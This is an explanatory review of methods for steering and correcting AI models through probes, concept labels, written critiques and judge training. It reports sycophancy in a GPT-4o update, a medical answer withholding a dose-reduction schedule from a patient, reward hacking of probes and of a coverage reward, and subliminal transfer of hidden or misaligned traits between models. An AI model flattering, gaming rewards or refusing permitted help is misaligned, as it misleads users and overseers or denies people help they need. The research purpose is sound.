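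Training against a probe can lead to reward hacking, because the model could learn to produce activations that score well on the probe. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training couldn't change. The trained model could still have learned wording that the probes scored incorrectly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims separately and found that the hallucination rate had fallen.

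Gemini, with web search, also labelled the examples used to train the probes, so the experiment doesn't measure leverage per human hour. It does show that probes trained on a fixed set of labels can score many new attempts. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini judge every attempt. If people had labelled the original examples, they would have faced a similar choice between training a probe once and checking every new attempt.

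### Does steering need detailed feedback?

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without training it, by adding a direction to its activations (*steering*). Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, derived such directions from written feedback. For each of 50 examples, they measured how adding the feedback to the prompt changed the model's sparse-autoencoder features, then averaged the changes. The feedback was either coarse, meaning a general policy such as a legal definition of hate speech, or granular, meaning a comment on one post.

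On the hate-speech data, comments on individual posts and judgements about the concept steered about equally well, and neither was consistently better. This may be because the comments were averaged over 50 posts. A comment on one post shifts the features partly in a way common to all hate speech and partly in a way specific to that post. Averaging keeps the common part and mostly cancels the rest, which turns the comments into something like a judgement about a concept. An overseer who plans to average comments like this might as well write one policy instead.

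That conclusion is based on a single run with one dataset, and only about 39 of the 50 examples had written comments. Steering was also unreliable. It raised the F1 score for detecting hate speech from 15.3 to 30.4 with Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 36.8 to 21.4 with Gemma-2-9B. Luo and colleagues conclude that steering didn't improve the models' understanding of the task.

### Missing and misnamed concepts

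An overseer can't judge a concept they aren't shown. If the dose model's concepts don't include the patient's age, nobody can remove it. The sparse autoencoders in the experiment by Marks and colleagues left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained, and that remainder could contain a shortcut. Methods that learn concepts from data, such as ProtoPDebug, reduce this problem because the network's own shortcuts tend to appear among the prototypes. Repeated rounds of feedback help with shortcuts that emerge later.

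An overseer can also give a feature the wrong name. One who sees it respond to "adult", "grown-up" and "over 18" may call it "adult patient", when it responds to any mention of age. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that findings about a model's internal workings are usually statistical descriptions, so edits based on them may have unintended effects. In the paper's tests of MEMIT, a method for changing a single fact in a model's weights, the edited models were asked about a different fact concerning the same subject. They ranked the newly inserted answer above the correct one about 75% of the time. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might also answer "Rome" when asked who designed it.

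Developers can guard against misnamed features by testing what each feature does. For example, they can switch off "adult patient" and check whether answers change for adults with four-dose orders but stay the same where age is a valid consideration. SHIFT passed a test of this kind, since agreement with gender fell almost to chance while accuracy on professions rose.

### Hidden information in a concept

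A concept can have the right name and still carry extra information, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the dose model gives the concept "the order is for three doses" a score of 0.91 for adults and 0.89 for children. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept looks accurate. But the part of the model that calculates the answer can use the difference to distinguish adults from children, even after the overseer has removed the concept "adult". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

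Leakage also interferes with correcting values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that when an overseer replaces 0.91 with 1, the hidden information disappears and the answer may get worse. Koh and colleagues likewise found that supplying the true values slightly increased the error of a model trained with too little weight on predicting concepts accurately.

Developers can test for leakage, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. They can predict the answer from concepts that should be irrelevant, first using the concepts' true values and then the model's own scores. If the model's scores predict the answer better, they contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead scrambles the concepts and checks whether accuracy stays above chance. It found strong leakage in one type of model that passes on continuous scores and no sign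 of it in another.

However, a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and an energy-based one scored 0.002. But the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so storing extra information in them wouldn't help it predict the answer.

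The most direct remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round each concept's value to 1 (yes) or 0 (no) before using it, so that 0.91 and 0.89 both become 1. Another is to penalize surplus information during training. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained this way improved steadily as simulated users corrected more of their concepts, as expected if the answer depends on what the concepts mean.

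*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that strictly limiting a model to its named concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. This can happen when the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a dose model with no concept for the daily maximum needs to get that information from somewhere else. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add unlabelled concepts to hold such information. The named concepts may then contain less leaked information, but the overseer can't tell what the unlabelled ones contain. If the missing information is legitimate, it is better to find out what it is and add it to the list.

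### Concepts that are valid only in some cases

Rejecting a concept in every case is harmful if the concept sometimes matters. Snow is good evidence that a picture shows winter but poor evidence that an animal is a wolf. ProtoPDebug handles this by keeping a separate list of forbidden concepts for each class. CBDebug doesn't, because it treats each concept as either relevant or irrelevant to the whole task.

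The dose model needs an even finer distinction, because age is irrelevant when the order states the number of doses but matters when the order says "usual schedule for age". Both orders may lead to the same answer, so a separate list for each answer wouldn't distinguish them. An overseer can state the exception in one sentence. Developers could also correct only the narrower concept, "age, when the order gives a number", but they would have to find or build a feature that matches it.

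## What can a written critique convey that a label cannot?

Besides stating an exception that a concept label can't express, a written critique can give a reason, name something missing or propose a repair.

A written critique can easily describe an omission, which is hard to mark with a label. If the dose model overlooks a daily limit of 250 mg, a critic can write, "You missed the daily limit, so divide 250, not 300, by three." *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives a similar example. A summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

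A critique used this way corrects only one answer. Developers have to train on it to improve later answers, and some training methods keep much more of its content than others.

### Reasons compared with yes-or-no labels

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested what a stated reason adds to a decision. They gave 303 people in the United States ten scenarios, each with a rule and a case that breaks it by a little or a lot. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. 92.3% of the people asked would buy it. Language models almost always refused to make such exceptions.

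The researchers measured the gap between people and a model as the difference between their refusal rates, averaged over cases. A model that always refuses the $10.01 flour is 92.3 percentage points away from people, since only 7.7% of them refuse. They then fine-tuned models on people's decisions in a single scenario, either as a bare "yes" or "no" or with each person's explanation.

| Training data | Gap for GPT-4o | Gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
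|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| 303 yes-or-no decisions | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9 points (50 examples) | 21.9 points (303 examples) |

For GPT-4o, 50 explanations closed more of the gap than 303 labels did. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the label-trained versions covered four scenarios and the explanation-trained versions five. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels alone did slightly better. DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that more labels can make up for missing explanations, but GPT-4o had as many labels as Gemini and improved much less. How much an explanation adds therefore seems to depend on how well the model can work out the rule from decisions alone.

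Models trained on explanations generalized to other situations. On the nine scenarios each model hadn't seen, the average gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. One participant would accept the return of a shirt that had arrived torn because "If it wasn't their fault, they shouldn't be held financially responsible." That principle applies to much more than shirts, while a "yes" doesn't show whether the decision depended on the damage, the price or the customer.

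These explanations are people's reasons for their own decisions, not critiques of a model's answers. To learn from a critique, the model also has to connect the comment with what it did wrong.

### Training on revised answers

The most direct method is to have the model read the critique and revise its answer, then fine-tune it on the revision. After reading "The number of doses comes from the order", the dose model might write a sound answer to a four-dose order. The developers then train it to give that answer to the original question, without the critique. They usually train only on revisions that improve on the first attempt.

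Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, turn this into a form of reinforcement learning that they call self-distillation:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A critic writes a critique of the answer.
3. The model reads the question, its answer and the critique, and writes a fresh answer that mentions neither the critique nor the first attempt.
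4. A program or a judge model scores both answers.
5. Training raises or lowers the probability of the revised answer given the question alone.

Step 5 matters because users rarely supply a critique, so the model has to do better on its first attempt. The weight on each revised answer is

weight = score of the revised answer − average score of the first answers

Suppose the dose model gives eight answers to a four-dose order and two are right, for an average of 0.25. After reading the critiques, it gets all eight right. Subtracting the original average gives each revised answer a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. Ordinary GRPO would instead subtract the average score of the revised answers, which is 1, so every weight would be zero even though the model had used the critiques to correct six mistakes. If each revision has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 43% chance that all eight are. When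 the original average is subtracted, a revision that is still wrong gets a weight of −0.25, so the model also learns from failed revisions.

The revised answers come from a model that has seen the critique, so they aren't a fair sample of what it would write without one. The standard correction multiplies each weight by the probability of the answer without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. This ratio is a product over all tokens, so it is extremely variable. A ratio of 0.95 per token becomes 0.006 after 100 tokens, while 1.05 becomes 132, so a few answers would dominate training. Song and colleagues left the correction out, which biases the update, but they got more stable training and better results than with limited versions of the correction. Self-distillation also did better than imitating only the correct revisions.

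### Learning to predict the critique

In a second method, the model learns to write the critique itself. The developers show it a question and its own answer, and add this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

loss = −log(probability the model gives to the critic's critique)

Song and colleagues argue that learning to criticize answers can help a model improve them when it rarely succeeds. A model that solves a share s of the problems needs on the order of 1/s attempts to estimate even one component of the right update from scores alone. Their model initially solved 0.1% of one kind of puzzle, so it would need about 1,000 attempts. But every failed attempt comes with a critique, and learning to predict critiques forces the model to represent features of its answers that scores rarely reveal. The proof covers a simplified model that trains on a fixed set of early attempts, so it explains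 why the method might help at the start better than it explains the final results.

The trained model can also criticize and revise its own drafts without outside help. This improved its answers further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Critiques against scores

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the critiques, which were up to 200 words long. They compared both methods with standard GRPO and with a version of GRPO that added a critique and a second attempt to each training example. In every test, the model had one attempt and received no critique.

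| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with second attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (grid puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
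| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Just showing the model a critique during training usually did little to improve its first attempts, except on Binary Matrix, where it accounted for nearly all of the gain. On the other two kinds of puzzle, accuracy more than doubled only when the training method used the critiques to change the first answer. The gains on competition mathematics were much smaller.

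In one Shortest Path puzzle, the model answered that no route existed. Under ordinary GRPO, it got stuck giving that answer for every grid, and a score of zero doesn't show what else to try. The critic pointed out that a particular move down was possible, and the model found the route when it revised its answer.

The critic had also listed every square on the route, which effectively gave away the answer. Part of the improvement therefore comes from transferring a large model's knowledge to one with about a thirtieth of the parameters. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence that only marked the previous answer as correct or incorrect, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the critiques contributed to the gain. But this test doesn't show how much of that contribution came from explaining mistakes and how much from supplying the solution.

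Other critiques did identify bad reasoning. In one logic puzzle, sages always tell the truth and fools always lie. The model concluded that Avery was a sage because he had called Lucas a sage, and the critic objected that this was circular. Avery is a sage in the puzzle's only solution, so the model had reached a true conclusion through invalid reasoning, as the dose model did on a three-dose order.

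A model can't learn from such a critique through self-distillation if its final answer is already right. When all eight answers to the three-dose order are 100 mg, the average first score is 1 and a sound revision also scores 1, so the revision gets zero weight. In most of the experiments by Song and colleagues, the exchange ended as soon as an answer was right, so the model wouldn't have revised it. Simple imitation works better here, because developers can fine-tune on the revision that reads the number three from the order. Critique prediction can also use the critique, since its loss doesn't depend on the score, but a model that learns to criticize the false reason may still give it.

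### Placing the feedback before the question

Developers can also put the feedback before the answer to teach the model which answers lead to which feedback. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) placed the feedback in front of each question and trained the model to produce the answer that had received it. At test time, they put praise in front of the question.

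By Bayes' rule, the ideal model of this kind follows

P(answer | question, feedback) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(feedback | question, answer)

Suppose the dose model reads the number of doses from the order in 25% of its answers and uses the patient's age in the other 75%. A reviewer writes "correctly takes the number of doses from the order" about 90% of the sound answers and, by mistake, about 5% of the others. Given that comment in advance, the model should produce a sound answer with probability

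0.25 × 0.90 / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.86

The calculation is the same for a three-dose order, because the comment depends on the reasoning, not the final number. Luo and colleagues discarded questions for which all eight sampled answers were right or all were wrong, so that order would have been excluded from their first stage of training.

In the second stage, the model answers questions prefixed with praise, receives new feedback on its answers, and trains on the new pairs. After both stages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 27.0%. GRPO reached 38.4%. A small model, GPT-5-nano, supplied both the critiques and GRPO's scores, so neither method had a better-informed judge. The critiques did about as well as the scores in mathematics.

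The trained model responded to the meaning of the feedback. On MATH500 it scored 68.5% when praise preceded the question and 17.1% when harsh criticism did, compared with 63.8% before training. But it also picked up unintended preferences. Some of the praise mentioned conciseness, so the model wrote shorter answers, received more of that praise, and shortened its answers further until training became unstable. Removing comments about length solved the problem.

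### Turning a critique into marked passages

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts critiques into the kind of passage-level reward that annotators' marks provide. GPT-4o reads an answer, reasons about its quality, writes a critique and lists the good and poor passages that the critique refers to. An 8-billion-parameter model learns to produce the same critique and list. During reinforcement learning, each token in a good passage gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor one gets −1, and the rest get 0.

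On the dose answer, the critique "the number of doses doesn't depend on age" would put −1 on "because adults take three doses".

The method did better than PPO with a single score per answer on all three kinds of task in the paper. On four coding benchmarks, the model trained with it averaged 66.1% correct, against 62.5% with PPO and 61.1% before training. On summaries of Reddit posts, it scored 0.291 on a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, against 0.262 with PPO and 0.259 with imitating revised summaries.

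Written reasoning helped GPT-4o choose the right passages. When it marked them without reasoning first, the coding average fell to 59.2%, below the untrained model's. For the summaries, using human feedback as the source of the marks gave a score of 0.286. GPT-4o's critiques were therefore about as useful as people's on this task, although one dataset isn't enough to show this holds generally.

The conversion keeps only the location of the problem, so a critique loses much of what distinguishes it from a span annotation. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The passages marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training makes the model less likely to write those words but doesn't teach it to mention the worry, so the method suits false statements better than omissions. Song and colleagues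 similarly object that the method reduces text to the same kind of numerical signal as ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Human critiques as a reference for judges

Human critiques can also train the models that judge answers. Such a judge typically compares two answers, writes a critique and names the better one. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by luck or for a trivial reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts come with a flawed critique, but only one of the three judges it names falls in that range. The share is 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialized 7-billion-parameter judge. When the verdict was wrong, the critique was almost always wrong too.

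Training on verdicts alone rewards these flawed critiques. The researchers therefore added a bonus for agreeing with a human critique of the same two answers:

- 0 if the verdict is wrong;
- 1 if the verdict is right;
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the similarity between the two critiques is above 0.5.

To measure similarity, a language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and computes an F1 score. Suppose the person makes two points, the judge makes three, and one point matches. One-third of the judge's points match and half of the person's points are covered, so F1 is 0.4, which is too low for the judge to get a bonus. A second match would raise F1 to 0.8, which is high enough. The researchers first rewarded only the share of the person's points that the judge covered, but the judge learned to list as many points as it could.

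A human critique makes this check much easier. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 49% of the time when it assessed each critique on its own, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with a human one. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that a modest model can recognize a good objection by comparison even when it can't assess one alone.

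Few datasets contain human critiques, so the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for pairs of answers without them. In the main experiment, people had written critiques for 36,255 of 164,062 pairs, or 22%. In a smaller test, human critiques on half of the pairs and MetaRM's predictions on the other half worked about as well as human critiques on all of them. This required retraining MetaRM as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only to the half with human critiques was worse than using no critiques, probably because the judge then received inconsistent rewards for similar work.

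The bonus improved the judge's verdicts modestly. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% across seven benchmarks. With it, the paper's reported average is 64.8%, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%, a gain of about two points. The judge's critiques changed more. They used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives instead of 1,633, with more words like "incorrect" and "unusable" and fewer like "comprehensive" and "clear". The improved judge also provided better rewards for training a chatbot. Four language models picked that chatbot's answers 52% of the time, and those of a chatbot trained with the verdict-only judge 39% of the time.

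### Vague, wrong and misunderstood critiques

Vague critiques can still be useful. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write each comment in two styles, one like a professional reviewer's and one like a casual user's, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". In a shorter version of their experiment, the trained model averaged 35.3% with reviewer-style comments and 32.8% with casual ones, compared with 27.0% for the untrained model.

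Vague critiques do more harm under some training methods than others. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model only to predict these brief critiques, its average fell to 9.1%. Critique prediction worked for Song and colleagues, who used more detailed critiques. They also combined the prediction loss with reinforcement learning, which kept training the model to answer.

A wrong critique is more dangerous when it happens to lead to a right answer, because checking final answers removes only critiques that lead to wrong ones. Suppose a critic reads the dose model's answer to a four-dose order and writes, "Adults take four doses, not three." The revised answer of 75 mg is correct, and self-distillation gives it a weight of +0.75, but the model has replaced one false rule with another. Only a new three-dose order for an adult would expose the mistake.

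Language models wrote most of the critiques in these experiments, so their reliability as critics matters. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that model-written critiques could help people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic for computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. But the critic also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer into changing correct code. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

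Even a correct critique is useless to a model that can't act on it. Saunders and colleagues found that large models could use critiques to improve their own summaries, while small ones showed no improvement. A model can learn from a step label without this ability, because the training method turns the label into a number. To learn from a critique, the model has to connect "the number of doses comes from the order" to its second step, and then apply it to every other order.

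Critics can also fail to mention faults they can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't express in their critiques.

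## Which failures can no one point to, and what feedback reaches them?

A written critique can describe a fault that has no clear location, but the critic has to notice it first. An overseer may be unable to point to a failure for at least six reasons, and the feedback that could help depends on which reason applies.

| Why nobody can point to it | Example | Feedback that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
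| Something is missing | Medical advice without the schedule the patient needs | Written critique, or a checklist drawn up in advance |
| Each part is acceptable but the whole is not | True statements in a misleading order | Outcome label on the whole text, or a critique of how the parts relate |
| It shows only across many answers | Flattery | Concept label, or a comparison of matched cases |
| The cue covers the whole input | A colour cast or a blur | Per-example flags that mark groups, or a concept label |
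| Nobody suspects it | A hospital's tag on an X-ray | Outcome labels on unfamiliar cases, or concept labels on features the model has learned |
| The cause leaves no readable sign in the data | A preference that passes between models through numbers | Outcome labels on the trained model's behaviour, or a flag on the source of the data |

### Something is missing

A patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and the next appointment with a new one is six weeks away. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) analysed five answers to this question from Claude Opus. All five correctly warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but none gave a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question was worded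 as a psychiatrist's request, all five answers gave a schedule and warned that ten days is too short to be safe.

The refusal is visible here because the model wrote that it wouldn't give a schedule. If it had left the schedule out without saying so, an annotator would have had no sentence to mark.

An overall verdict can miss an omission too. Gemini 3 Flash scored answers for harm by omission and gave a zero to 477 of the 551 answers in which a more structured evaluation had found such harm. Two doctors who used the same scoring rules agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the misses to the rules rather than to Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the structured evaluation, which included a checklist of six to eight critical actions that a doctor had written for each scenario. A checklist lets the annotator record that an action is missing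 and shows which kinds of action are missing. On actions that conflict with safety training, models did 13.1 percentage points worse for patients than for doctors, with no significant difference on the others.

Marking only what is wrong in an answer can make omissions more common. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, found that most severe errors were omissions, and that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of its cases. Yet an empty answer contains no error to mark. Gringras argues, but does not test, that models learn to withhold information when training penalizes harmful statements much more than omissions. If a useful answer earns 1 point, a dangerous one loses 20, and the model has a 10% chance of giving a dangerous one, answering earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points on average. Refusing is then the better choice if it loses no points, but answering is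 better if refusing loses 3.

### Each part is acceptable but the whole is not

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) made misleading texts out of true statements. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events and had GPT-4o-mini retell the events in a different order. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later leaves him and goes out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

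GPT-4o-mini then had to tell the accurate summaries from the misleading ones. It scored 50.5 when it checked one fact at a time and 64.2 when it judged the whole text, where 50 is chance. Checking facts one at a time did worse because it missed the order of events, which was the only thing wrong with the misleading summaries. These were small models by current standards, but a stronger model that checked each fact separately would face the same problem.

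Finer feedback can work if it covers relations between the parts. When the researchers added a check on the order of events, their method beat earlier fact-by-fact methods by more than 8%. But ten events form 45 pairs, so a person can't check every relation in a long text. It is quicker to read the whole text, notice that it misleads, and write "the violence came first".

### A tendency that shows only across many answers

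On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

A single answer rarely proves flattery, because the praise may be deserved. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and a model praises 80 out of 100. An honest reviewer would praise about 50, give or take 5, so the total is strong evidence of flattery. Developers can also show the model the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its answers.

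User ratings helped cause the sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while 70% of users approve of the candid answer and 90% approve of the flattering one. If the total reward is the main signal plus w times the approval rate, the flattering answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds 1.

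According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a few testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after users rated it well in trials. The testers were right, but their remark was about the model as a whole and didn't identify what to correct.

A concept label does identify sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes training that stops the model from agreeing more often with users' opinions but otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would produce. Developers can do this only after someone has named agreement as the problem and found a way to measure it.

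### A cue that covers the whole input

Outlining the clothing in an image couldn't correct a network that relied on a colour cast, because the cast tinted the clothing too. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution maps and a method that tests for named concepts could reveal the tag and the stripes, but neither reliably revealed the blur. Like the colour cast, the blur changed the quality of the image without adding an object to it, though it affected only the background.

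A more direct test doesn't require the cue to have a location in the image, so it works as well for a blur as for a tag. The researchers took images that a classifier did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the cue, and counted how many it now assigned to that class. They concluded that the classifier relied on the cue if the share was above 85% and ignored it if the share was below 10%. Once someone has thought of blur as a possible cue, an overseer can flag images as blurred or sharp so that developers can balance the groups, or the developers can blur training images at random.

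### A shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

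| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw an explanation but no warning gave the shortcut model a 3 instead of a 4, so they had doubts but didn't reject it. People who saw influential training examples rated the sound model just as low. Only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model.

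One reason is that an attribution map can highlight a hospital tag only if the image contains one, so an overseer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at the right image. Attribution maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag in models that ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing them. But an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut that a person doesn't notice, and the study with participants measured whether people noticed it.

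Two other kinds of feedback require less of the overseer. Outcome labels on X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use the tag would show that accuracy drops there, but not why. Methods that display the features a network has learned, such as ProtoPDebug, let an overseer recognize a tag without having thought of it beforehand.

### A cause with no readable sign in the data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the standard experiment:

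1. A "teacher" model receives the instruction to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers.
2. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, even though an annotator reading the training data would see only numbers. Cloud and colleagues observed this reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for four animals in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They also showed that misaligned behaviour can pass to a student this way. In the replication, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training.

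*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether the numbers are a code for the animal that other models can learn, using Qwen and another model, OLMo. After training on numbers from a Qwen instructed to love dogs, OLMo named dogs in 13.2% of its answers, compared with 11.9% before. When Qwen was trained on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo, its rate fell from 10.1% to 5.2%. According to the paper, the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and a student with the same weights learns a similar shift when it imitates the numbers. Later work has found some transfer between different models when the teacher answers a wide range of questions.

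The effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights whose size is set by its rank. The wolf rate was 50.4% at rank 32, but 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. It also fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard system prompt used in training. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect is usually absent under full training, but they restored it with penalties that limit how much the model changes. The effect is therefore not specific to LoRA, and developers often use such penalties.

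Other replications vary as much. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found clear transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), summaries transmitted a preference for whales, which appeared in nearly 100% of answers, but did not transmit a preference for giraffes.

Readable text can hide a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins wrote faithful paraphrases of other texts. Training a student model on them raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) studies a model that passes on its preference by judging another model's number sequences, so feedback from an AI judge can also transmit a hidden trait.

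Flagging the responsible examples works only sometimes. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) ranked the training data by estimated influence on the student's preference. For one model and a preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset, and removing the top-ranked examples also reduced the preference. The ranking was much less useful for elephants. Removing whole examples generally worked less well than removing tokens, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many examples.

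A more promising approach is to turn the trait into words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that makes the numbers most probable. If s* is the teacher's real instruction, the average loss under another instruction s is

loss(s) = constant + average KL divergence of the replies under s from the replies under s*

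The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they match, so in theory the real instruction fits the data best. No one can try every possible instruction, but the team's search method found one that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven standard search methods never did. An overseer can reject "a profound love for cats" at a glance, and so can give a concept label where there was nothing to label before.

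Without such a method, an overseer has to judge the student's behaviour, and will find the preference only by asking about it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. If an overseer then flagged a teacher model as bad, that one flag would apply to all the data it had produced.

### Detecting a fault and correcting it

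Users sometimes notice faults that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted four kinds of error in answers to each of 500 difficult questions. One error removed the condition from a database command that was supposed to delete inactive accounts, so the command deleted every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers. The table shows how often they fixed the error, depending on the feedback they received.

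| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the model only that a problem exists produced about a third of the gain from full instructions. Describing the problem and its solution produced the rest. A person who only detects a fault can therefore help, but a model that can't find the fault itself benefits much more from an explanation.

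A model that knew about the planted errors wrote this feedback, so the researchers repeated the test with comments from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain, because human judgments agreed only weakly with the automatic ones on whether a problem was fixed.

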